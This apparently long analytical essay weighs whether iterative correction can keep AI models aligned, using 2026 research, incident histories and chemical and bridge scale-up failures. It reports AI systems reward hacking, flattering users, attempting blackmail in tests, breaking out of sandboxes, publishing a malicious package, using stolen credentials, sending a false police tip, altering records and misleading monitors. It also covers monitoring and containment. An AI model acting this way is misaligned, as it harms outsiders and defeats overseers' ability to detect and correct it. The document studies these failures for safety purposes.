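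Much simpler learners can lose a restraint almost at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small simulated networks that learned good conduct and then had further training that favoured getting the task done. Without reminders of the earlier lessons, their probability of breaking the rules rose from less than 0.7% to more than 99% after they had met each situation no more than five times. Networks that kept repeating those lessons broke the rules at most 0.01% of the time. Bad habits could last much longer. Some networks had the task-focused training first, and they still broke the rules about a tenth of the time after much longer training in good conduct.

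Developers would not want every trained behaviour to persist, because if they have taught a model a mistaken rule, they need that rule to be easy to change. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky". Later training can easily remove some safe behaviour, yet a model may also keep to a decision when a legitimate operator tells it to do something else, and further training sometimes makes it more resistant to such instructions.

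### Alignment as steering

Millidge also argues for renewing corrections in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), which imagines engineers who try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and never adjusting its course. Turbulence shifts the angle slightly, the rocket misses by millions of kilometres, and the engineers conclude that space travel is impossible. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure their course and correct it on the way.

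Millidge thinks that much of the pessimism about alignment comes from a similar mistake. If developers had to give an AI perfect values and then let it improve itself without interference, they would almost certainly fail. With feedback control, they would measure the model's alignment after each round of improvement, compare it with a target, and adjust the model. The initial model would only have to be aligned well enough for developers to correct it, and Millidge suggests that models such as Claude may already meet that standard.

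A controller can be far simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without any model of how heat moves through it. People and weaker AI systems might likewise be able to supervise a stronger AI, but unlike a room, that AI could learn to fool them.

According to Millidge, the method has four requirements. The sensors, such as tests and interpretability tools, must cover most of the ways a model can become misaligned. Developers must be able to define the target precisely enough to measure how far the model is from it. They must also be able to push the model reliably in the intended direction, though they need not know exactly how far each adjustment will move it. And they must do all this quickly compared with how fast the model changes.

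A made-up example shows why delay matters. Suppose there is an ideal level of caution, and a model starts one unit too compliant. Each round of self-improvement would enlarge its deviation by 20%, but developers also apply a correction equal to half the deviation they last measured. If their measurement is d rounds old, the deviation x changes as follows:

x(n+1) = 1.2x(n) − 0.5x(n−d)

Negative numbers in the table mean that the model has become too cautious:

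| Round | No correction | No delay | Three rounds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.06 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 0.01 | −2.8 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.001 | 4.4 |

Developers who respond at once soon remove the problem. If they respond three rounds late, they keep correcting in the same direction after the model has passed the ideal level, and each swing is larger than the last. They could bring the swings under control by correcting 30% of the measured deviation instead of half, though the deviation would first grow to about 1.8. With a delay of five rounds or more, no fixed percentage would work.

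Millidge proposes pausing the AI after each round until the developers have caught up. Rocket engineers can't do this, because a rocket keeps moving while they think. In the example, a pause would make the last column the same as the one before it. But a company with competitors might not pause for long enough.

The condition about adjustments is also harder to meet than it sounds. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers, on models with known faults. It raised sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by about 20% in a model that had only had its initial training, but made almost no difference in a version that had also learned from human feedback. It reduced reward hacking in both by about 15%. Developers who had tried it only on the second version would not have expected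 it to increase sycophancy in the first.

Training that corrected an old model can also teach a new one something different. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but came to hold different values because they had earlier read different documents about how they should behave. Developers who repeat old training on a new model therefore have to check what the new model learned from it.

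Commenters on Millidge's essay mostly agreed that feedback would be necessary, but doubted that anyone knew how to provide it. One argued that if developers could reliably measure a model's distance from good values, they could train it to reduce that distance and would not need control theory. This is a little unfair, because a model that keeps changing would still need repeated correction. But the commenter is right that feedback can't make up for inaccurate measurements. If a hidden fault causes a test to show perfect alignment when the true deviation is 0.3, the controller won't correct it.

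Another commenter thought Millidge had misread the pessimists. In the commenter's view, they believe that an AI has the wrong goals from the start and accepts correction only while it is too weak to gain by resisting, not that a nearly aligned AI drifts a little further off course with each round. Its behaviour would change suddenly while its goals stayed the same, so developers who measured behaviour would have had no drift to correct.

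### A model correcting its successor

Anthropic has begun to test whether AI can correct alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in small open models. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score.

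The researchers then applied each chosen method to a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original, and the method still helped. This is evidence that the same method can correct a larger model, but because they trained the larger models afresh, it doesn't show that a correction persists as a single model grows. The largest models in this part of the study were also far smaller than today's leading ones.

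A second experiment came closer to what developers would need. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

On Epoch's capability index, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. That gap equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate and is smaller than the usual uncertainty in the scores. The early Opus 4.8 had also already learned some good behaviour. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures they were trying to fix, and did not check whether the improvements would last through much longer reinforcement learning.

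Byrnes could accept all of this, because he concedes that continuous realignment would prevent a sharp left turn in AIs with much the same concepts and powers as their supervisors. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly meet that condition. He doubts the similarity will last, because an AI that makes its own discoveries will acquire ideas its supervisors lack. As long as people take part in each discovery, they can decide what they think of it and tell the AI. If the AI makes a hundred discoveries on its own, they may no longer understand the choices they are supposed to judge.

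He sees a timing problem in using AI to help the supervisors keep up. He finds it plausible that AI tools could make alignment researchers 50% more productive. But he thinks an AI that could replace them, or make them ten times as productive, would already need to be able to make discoveries by itself, an ability he considers dangerous. Developers would then be relying on the system they were trying to make safe.

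The results of Chen and colleagues weaken this argument in the case of failures that people already know how to measure. Their agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from, and the agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had no chance to revise them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes similar success at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, its agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

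In both projects the agents could use a score to see which ideas worked, so they did not need the independent judgement that Byrnes is worried about. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own work. An agent has no score to improve when a failure is too new to have a benchmark. If harder failures appear only after a model has worked for days, each experiment will take days instead of half an hour, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability. In Millidge's terms, the sensor would slow down as the system sped up.

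### Iterating towards an AI that accepts correction

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, asks whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it until it accepts correction fully. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms says trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but he disagrees with Wentworth that failure is certain.

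Harms uses the example of Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*. Thousands of copies of her work together at high speed, each roughly as clever as a very able person. Her developers can read her thoughts and control how many copies run, and specialists examine her network for signs of deception. Her training includes many examples of accepting shutdown and of reporting other copies that scheme. Some of the examples contain mistakes, so her idea of what it means to accept correction is slightly wrong.

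An AI that accepts correction would help people repair it by searching itself for faults and reporting them. If each repair made it better at finding and reporting faults, later repairs would be easier. Harms also thinks that accepting correction is a much simpler target than human values as a whole, so people could make progress on defining it without having to trust the AI's arguments.

He still sees three main ways to fail. Yunna might suddenly become much more capable, she might deceive her developers, or they might be confused about what they want from her. He gives these a 25%, 50% and 70% chance of causing disaster. Treating them as independent, he multiplies the chances of avoiding each:

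0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms calls this thinking aloud. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. With the same three estimates, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers tend to occur together, or as low as zero if they rarely do.

In the comments, Wentworth disputes that Yunna would help. Training can reward her for producing reports that look like the result of searching her own mind, but it can't directly reward the search. Faking the reports may be easier than searching, and people also invent explanations for how they reached an answer. Harms replies that a teacher can't directly see whether a student understands algebra either, but can gather evidence, though not proof, by setting harder problems, leaving the room and asking the student to explain the principles.

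Wentworth answers that people who measure one thing as a substitute for another usually aren't measuring what they think they are. He thinks fields that make progress mostly avoid this problem, for instance because enough customers can tell when a product is bad.

Anthropic's attempt to repair Claude's behaviour in dilemmas gives some support to both Wentworth and Harms. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test raised Claude's scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere, as Wentworth would expect. The researchers discovered this by running a different set of tests, and then found a kind of training that improved results on both, as Harms hopes would happen. However, the model was not capable enough to predict the second set of tests.

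## What happened to known failures from one model to the next

The history of released models can show how long a company takes to notice a fault in a real product, and whether it repairs the fault before it builds the next model. Controlled experiments can't show either, though they can show whether a correction transfers. The history is harder to interpret than an experiment because companies change many things between releases, often including the tests.

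### Two faults that users noticed

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and insulted or threatened people. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the preview opened, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. This prevented the long chats in which Sydney usually appeared, but the model would presumably have behaved as before in longer ones. A year later, users of Copilot, the chatbot's successor, found a prompt that made it call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Sydney had often appeared without any such prompt, so the fault had become harder to trigger but still existed.

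OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faster correction. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

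The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company had expected "a fairly subtle update", and it concluded that no launch is small. This is a problem for the correction argument, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal even when its abilities barely change.

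OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, results on the standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future launches over faults in behaviour.

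Sycophancy fell in OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. When the model launched that August, OpenAI reported sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. But of the ten failures that Anthropic's automated researchers tried to reduce in small models, they reduced sycophancy least.

OpenAI could act within days because it had an older version to restore, and because millions of people were talking to the new one. Restoring an old model stops further harm but can't undo harm already done, such as data theft.

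### From coding shortcuts to stolen credentials

Reward hacking has persisted through many more models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. In May, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for those two models, treats reward hacking as a specific risk with its own evaluations.

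Once models worked as agents, finishing a task by improper means could do more harm than produce a misleading test score, and later tests covered reckless and destructive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Claude Mythos Preview failed a test of reckless actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview did less well on a test in the programming tool Claude Code, for which testers wrote the start of the model's response.

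The newest figures, from Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, give the share of scenarios in which a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside the sandbox (as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later models |
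|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts on tasks prone to them | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: 65% less likely |
| Reckless actions | Opus 4.5: 25% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Destructive actions in Claude Code | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Severely harmful action in a replica of a real incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

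Only figures in the same row of the table are comparable. The 0.8% for Mythos Preview and the 39% for Mythos 5 come from different tests, so they don't show that recklessness rose almost fiftyfold.

Every row shows an improvement, but the table leaves out a setback. In Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. Someone who had seen only the April results for Mythos Preview would probably have expected the opposite.

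Mythos 5 had already shown the possible consequences of this outside a simulation. Anthropic reports that during one of the exercises that a configuration error had connected to the real internet, the model tried to set up an email account. It needed a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, but ended up using a free email service instead. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

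In some ways the correction argument predicts this sequence, because milder versions came first. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to a computer's processes. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents more severe cases of known failures. But the mild cases did not lead to a sufficient correction. Anthropic had seen recklessness in Mythos Preview, yet a worse form appeared in Mythos 5, and tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

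The later improvement has no clear explanation either. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 used to dismiss signs that its targets were real. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a separate test, and suggests that this may explain some of the progress. A company that reduces a fault without fully understanding it will find it hard to predict what would bring the fault back.

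Some of the measured rates fell, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in the Mythos 5.1 system card, because the incidents had made it less certain. Evaluation awareness is another reason to be cautious about the November figures.

### A failure that may have changed form

Blackmail is the clearest example of a correction that fixed the behaviour it targeted. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in some of Anthropic's fictional tests. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

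Anthropic's case studies from summer 2026 found other kinds of misconduct. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. In some cases a model was trying to protect another model or influence an evaluation. A company still running only the blackmail test would have recorded no failures.

These findings don't show that training turned one kind of misconduct into another, because the newer scenarios were different and the older models might have behaved just as badly in them. Running the new tests on the old models would help distinguish a fault that had changed form from one that nobody had looked for.

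### Seventy-two days in the logs

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several less serious failures on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. In different cases, Claude had:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone
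- got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

The company said these cases had minimal impact. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

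One of the failures occurred on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form as if it might have information about an unsolved murder. The false tip went to spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

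| Failure | When it began | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | 3 days |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| False police tip from Haiku 4.5 | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 72 days |

The delays differed because GPT-4o's flattery appeared on millions of screens, while Haiku 4.5's false police tip was in a log that nobody had read. The models' capability had little to do with it, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. As agents do more work that nobody watches, more failures are likely to sit unread in logs, unless companies have monitors that read the logs as the agents write them.

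Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the earlier incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. These results are encouraging for failures like the known ones, but Anthropic already knew what to test for.

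Developers may also need time to understand an incident after they notice it. On July 30, Anthropic described the first three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, based on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. On September 9, after 41 days of further work, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements, and classed the models' behaviour as misaligned. Fixing the internet connection had been the obvious repair, but the new diagnosis meant that the models needed correcting too.

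Other organizations also had to change their testing practices. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately provided internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

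### Two pauses at OpenAI

Finding a fault in time helps only if the developers are willing to stop while they repair it. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, another model in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classifies as Critical. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

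OpenAI had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools, but it now required monitoring of all such training and evaluation runs for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. A competitor that skipped monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable.

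The company was also strengthening its network controls so that one compromised system would not be enough to let a model onto the internet. But on September 20, 33 days after the announcement, an agent in training that was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the domain name filtering. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

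OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. This second escape did much less harm than the break-in at Hugging Face, but the August repairs were either incomplete or inadequate. Some of the new controls were still being installed, which suggests that training had resumed before the repairs were finished.

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's next repair, which replaced restricted internet access with an offline environment. The company's strongest models then attacked this environment and found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This is probably the best example from 2026 of the correction loop working as its supporters hope, because OpenAI was looking for weaknesses before another model could exploit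 them. A stronger model might still find a route that these models missed.

By November 18, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training through to release, frontier training had no live internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff first used the full hour that the August rules allowed for raising and checking an alert, the faster switch would shorten the total time very little.

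Most of these measures limit what a misaligned model can reach without changing what it tries to do. OpenAI also applied its alignment training at more stages, but good containment could prevent harm even if that training had no effect. But the correction argument holds only if developers repair the model itself before they build one they can't contain.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would address Christiano's worry that nothing forces companies to solve alignment before they move on. For now, OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to anticipate.

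### Repairs and release dates

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 63 days later. At that pace, Anthropic will on average release at least one successor before anyone notices a fault that takes 72 days to notice, as the false police tip did. The January break-in went unnoticed for more than three times the 63 days between the two announcements.

Correcting the fault in Mythos 5 took more than one release. Anthropic disclosed the PyPI incident 51 days after announcing the model and published its diagnosis after 92 days. By then it already had Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the replica, a worrying rate. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 later had rates of only about 3%, though on a different test. The fault therefore shrank considerably over about five months.

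Those next models were no less capable of doing harm. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests. The improvement in behaviour is more impressive because it did not come from making the model weaker. But Anthropic also built another model before it had finished correcting the failures of the last one.

When repairs take longer than one release, faults can overlap, and Mythos 5 was nearly an example of the danger. It had two faults that would each have been easier to deal with alone. Its recklessness led it to attack real systems, and its biased reasoning would have persuaded a monitor that the attack was harmless.

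OpenAI's pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That may be enough to close a known security gap, but it is far less than the 72 days or seven months that Anthropic took to notice some of its failures. Developers would need longer pauses, or much faster detection, to find the failures they have missed as well as repair the ones they know about. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about six weeks after training resumed.

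### Two readings of the record

Supporters of the correction loop can find a good deal of evidence here. Sycophancy, blackmail and recklessness all fell after developers began to measure them. The worst incidents of 2026 had milder precursors, and none caused large-scale irreversible harm. Two competing companies disclosed embarrassing failures, and one of them stopped its most valuable training runs at considerable cost. The repairs were slow and sometimes incomplete, but developers got several chances to fix each fault, as gradual progress is supposed to allow.

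A sceptic will reply that people can learn from this record only because they survived every failure in it. The failures were also limited in kind. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude tried too hard to finish its assigned task, but the company found no sign that it had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond that task. Soares's prediction is mainly about systems that resist correction because they have goals of their own, and he would expect developers to make progress on milder faults before systems begin to resist.

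The point about survival is fair but easy to overstate, because developers could have survived and still found that their repairs never worked, or that each new model was worse than the last on every measure. Neither happened, so the record is evidence that developers can reduce faults they know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence that they would finish in time, since the repairs to Mythos 5 overlapped with its successors and OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September escape.

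Harm can also rise while failure rates fall. The breakout rate in the weakened sandbox fell by a factor of about 12.6 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If agents had four times as many opportunities to break out, and the average breakout did just over three times as much damage, the expected harm would be unchanged.

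## What engineering scale-up failures show

For centuries, engineers have enlarged designs that worked, and official inquiries have explained many of the failures. Chemical reactors, bridges and rockets don't hide their faults or resist repair. If gradual scale-up can go wrong even for them, the correction argument could fail without any deception by an AI. The relevant facts in each case are how large the step was, whether anyone had a warning, and whether corrections that worked at the smaller scale still worked at the larger one.

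### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of its owners, a chemist, made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor in 2000 and 2001. At that size, the reaction sometimes needed heating but never cooling. In January 2004, T2 made its first batch in a 2,450-gallon (about 9,270-litre) reactor. The Board describes no reactor of intermediate size.

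Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains the danger in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*. A reaction gives off heat throughout the liquid, but the vessel loses heat only through its surface. A vessel k times as long in every direction holds k³ times as much liquid but has only k² times as much surface, so each litre has 1/k as much cooling surface. T2's large reactor had 9,270 times the volume of its laboratory reactor. If the two had the same shape, the large one was about 21 times as long in every direction, and each litre in it had about 1/21 as much cooling surface.

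| Volume | Relative length | Cooling surface per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 | 100% |
| 10 litres | 2.2 | 46% |
| 100 litres | 4.6 | 22% |
| 1,000 litres | 10 | 10% |
| 9,270 litres | 21 | 4.8% |

Somewhere in this range, the reaction changed from one that needed heating to one that needed cooling. If T2 had built a 10-litre reactor and then a 100-litre one, it might well have noticed the change in a vessel too small to destroy the plant. So far, this supports the case for small steps.

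Higher temperatures make the problem worse. The European Union's Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB) explains that as a mixture gets hotter, the vessel's heat loss rises linearly, while the reaction's heat output rises exponentially. Suppose a reaction runs at 177°C inside a jacket of water boiling at 100°C, with twice as much cooling as it needs. Suppose also that its heat output doubles with every 10°C rise. If the mixture warms by 12°C, the reaction gives off 2.3 times as much heat, but the jacket removes only about 16% more. That uses up the spare cooling, and with any further warming the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, so the temperature keeps rising.

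T2 had early warnings. Batch 1 heated up unexpectedly, so the company added cooling to the first stage of the process. Batch 5 ran out of control, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating a batch to find the cause. After Batch 11, it told its investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, at Batch 42, it made the batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of a new safety analysis. The change may have reduced the cooling surface per litre by anything from almost nothing to a quarter, depending on how full the reactor already was.

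On December 19, 2007, the cooling failed during Batch 175. The mixture passed 390°F (199°C), and the sodium in it began to react violently with the solvent. The reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32.

The owners probably did not know that this second reaction was possible. It begins at 390°F, and the chemist's laboratory tests had never gone above 380°F. T2 normally ran the first stage at about 350°F, which left a margin of about 40°F (22°C). *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, gives a general rule of staying at least 100°C below the temperature at which a known dangerous reaction begins. But T2 could not apply the rule to a reaction it had not discovered, and making more batches at the usual temperature would never have revealed it.

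The added cooling controlled the heat for almost four years, but it left a single water system, with no backup, as the only thing preventing a runaway reaction in each batch. The reactor had an emergency vent, but T2 had sized it for normal operation. The Board calculated that the vent would probably have prevented the disaster if T2 had set it to open at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400. Successful batches could not expose this mistake because they never needed the emergency vent.

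T2 made 133 batches at the larger size before the one that exploded. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only explosion rates above about 2.2% per batch. T2 was making three batches a week by the end, so a 2.2% rate would have meant an explosion about every 15 weeks.

### Nine per cent more dye

T2 arguably didn't scale up in small steps, at least at first. Morton International came closer. It made a yellow dye in Paterson, New Jersey, and in 1996 it moved production from 1,000-gallon kettles to 2,000-gallon ones and increased the batch size by about 9%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these changes reduced the cooling surface per gallon by 10%. The temperature had exceeded its limit in 5 of 25 batches before the changes, and it did so in 3 of the first 6 afterwards. The next batch, in April 1998, blew the hatch off the kettle and injured nine workers.

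Morton's operators had seen and recorded eight batches overheating. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Morton International Explosion*, the company investigated none of them. The temperature had come back down each time, which may have looked like evidence that the operators could handle overheating.

The increase in hot batches, from five of the first 25 to three of the last six, could have been chance. If the eight hot batches had been spread at random among the 31, at least three would have fallen in the last six about 16% of the time, so it would have been reasonable to ask for more data. But Morton had better evidence in its files. In 1989, its own researchers had recommended testing the reaction under the worst conditions and fitting an emergency shutdown system. The company did neither, and the people running the plant did not know that a runaway was possible.

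The Board's report on T2 describes other cases. MFG Chemical tried a process in a 30-gallon reactor three times, changed the recipe, and then made its first batch in a 4,000-gallon reactor. It lost control of the reaction, which released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to the hospital. The 30-gallon reactor was an intermediate size, but the final one was still 133 times larger, with about a fifth of the cooling surface per gallon. At Synthron, in North Carolina, managers enlarged a recipe because a customer had ordered slightly more than a normal batch would produce. They added all of the extra ingredient at the start, which more than doubled the rate at which the reaction gave off heat. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14.

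Chemists have understood runaway reactions for decades, but not every plant has that knowledge. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* describes a fatal explosion in November 2024 in a 2,500-gallon reactor that made caramel colouring. A correction that works can still fail to help a company that never learned about it or decided not to pay for it.

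### Longer girders and thinner decks

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester opened in 1846. Cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron bars carried its three 98-foot spans. Engineers had used girders like these for years, mostly on shorter spans. On May 24, 1847, workmen spread stone over the timber deck to protect it from fire, which added weight to the bridge. A girder broke under a train later that day, and five people died. When the government's investigator sent a locomotive over the surviving girders, they sagged several inches.

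Engineers still disagree about why the girder broke. Some blame a crack that grew with each passing train. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, in their 1977 study of structural accidents, thought the girder had twisted sideways, which shorter girders were too stocky to do. If an engineer doubles a girder's length without changing its cross-section, an evenly spread load bends it four times as hard, and it can take only about half as much bending before it twists. Its margin against breaking falls to a quarter of what it was, but its margin against twisting falls to about an eighth. An engineer who checks only for breaking will overestimate safety more and more as girders get longer.

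The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its main span was a third shorter than the Golden Gate's, so by the most obvious measure it wasn't a step forward at all. But its deck was extraordinarily thin and narrow for its length:

| Bridge | Main span | Span divided by girder depth | Span divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 168 | 47 |
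| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 ft | 350 | 72 |

*Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) explains that the original design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a deck stiffened by trusses 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer, replaced the trusses with girders 8 feet deep, which cut the cost to $6.4 million. He relied on a theory that a suspension bridge's own weight does much to keep it steady, and other large bridges had already been built that way. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT), his design fully met the accepted theory of its day. Engineers who have studied the original truss design believe that a bridge built to it would still be standing.

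The Tacoma Narrows Bridge showed obvious signs of trouble before it collapsed. Its deck moved up and down so much during construction that workers called the bridge Galloping Gertie. The authorities hired Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor, to study the motion, and tried tying the girders down, adding sloping cables and fitting hydraulic dampers. The cables slipped, and the dampers worked less well than similar ones had on other bridges. Farquharson then tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended curved shields to smooth the airflow. The bridge authority approved them in early November, just before the collapse.

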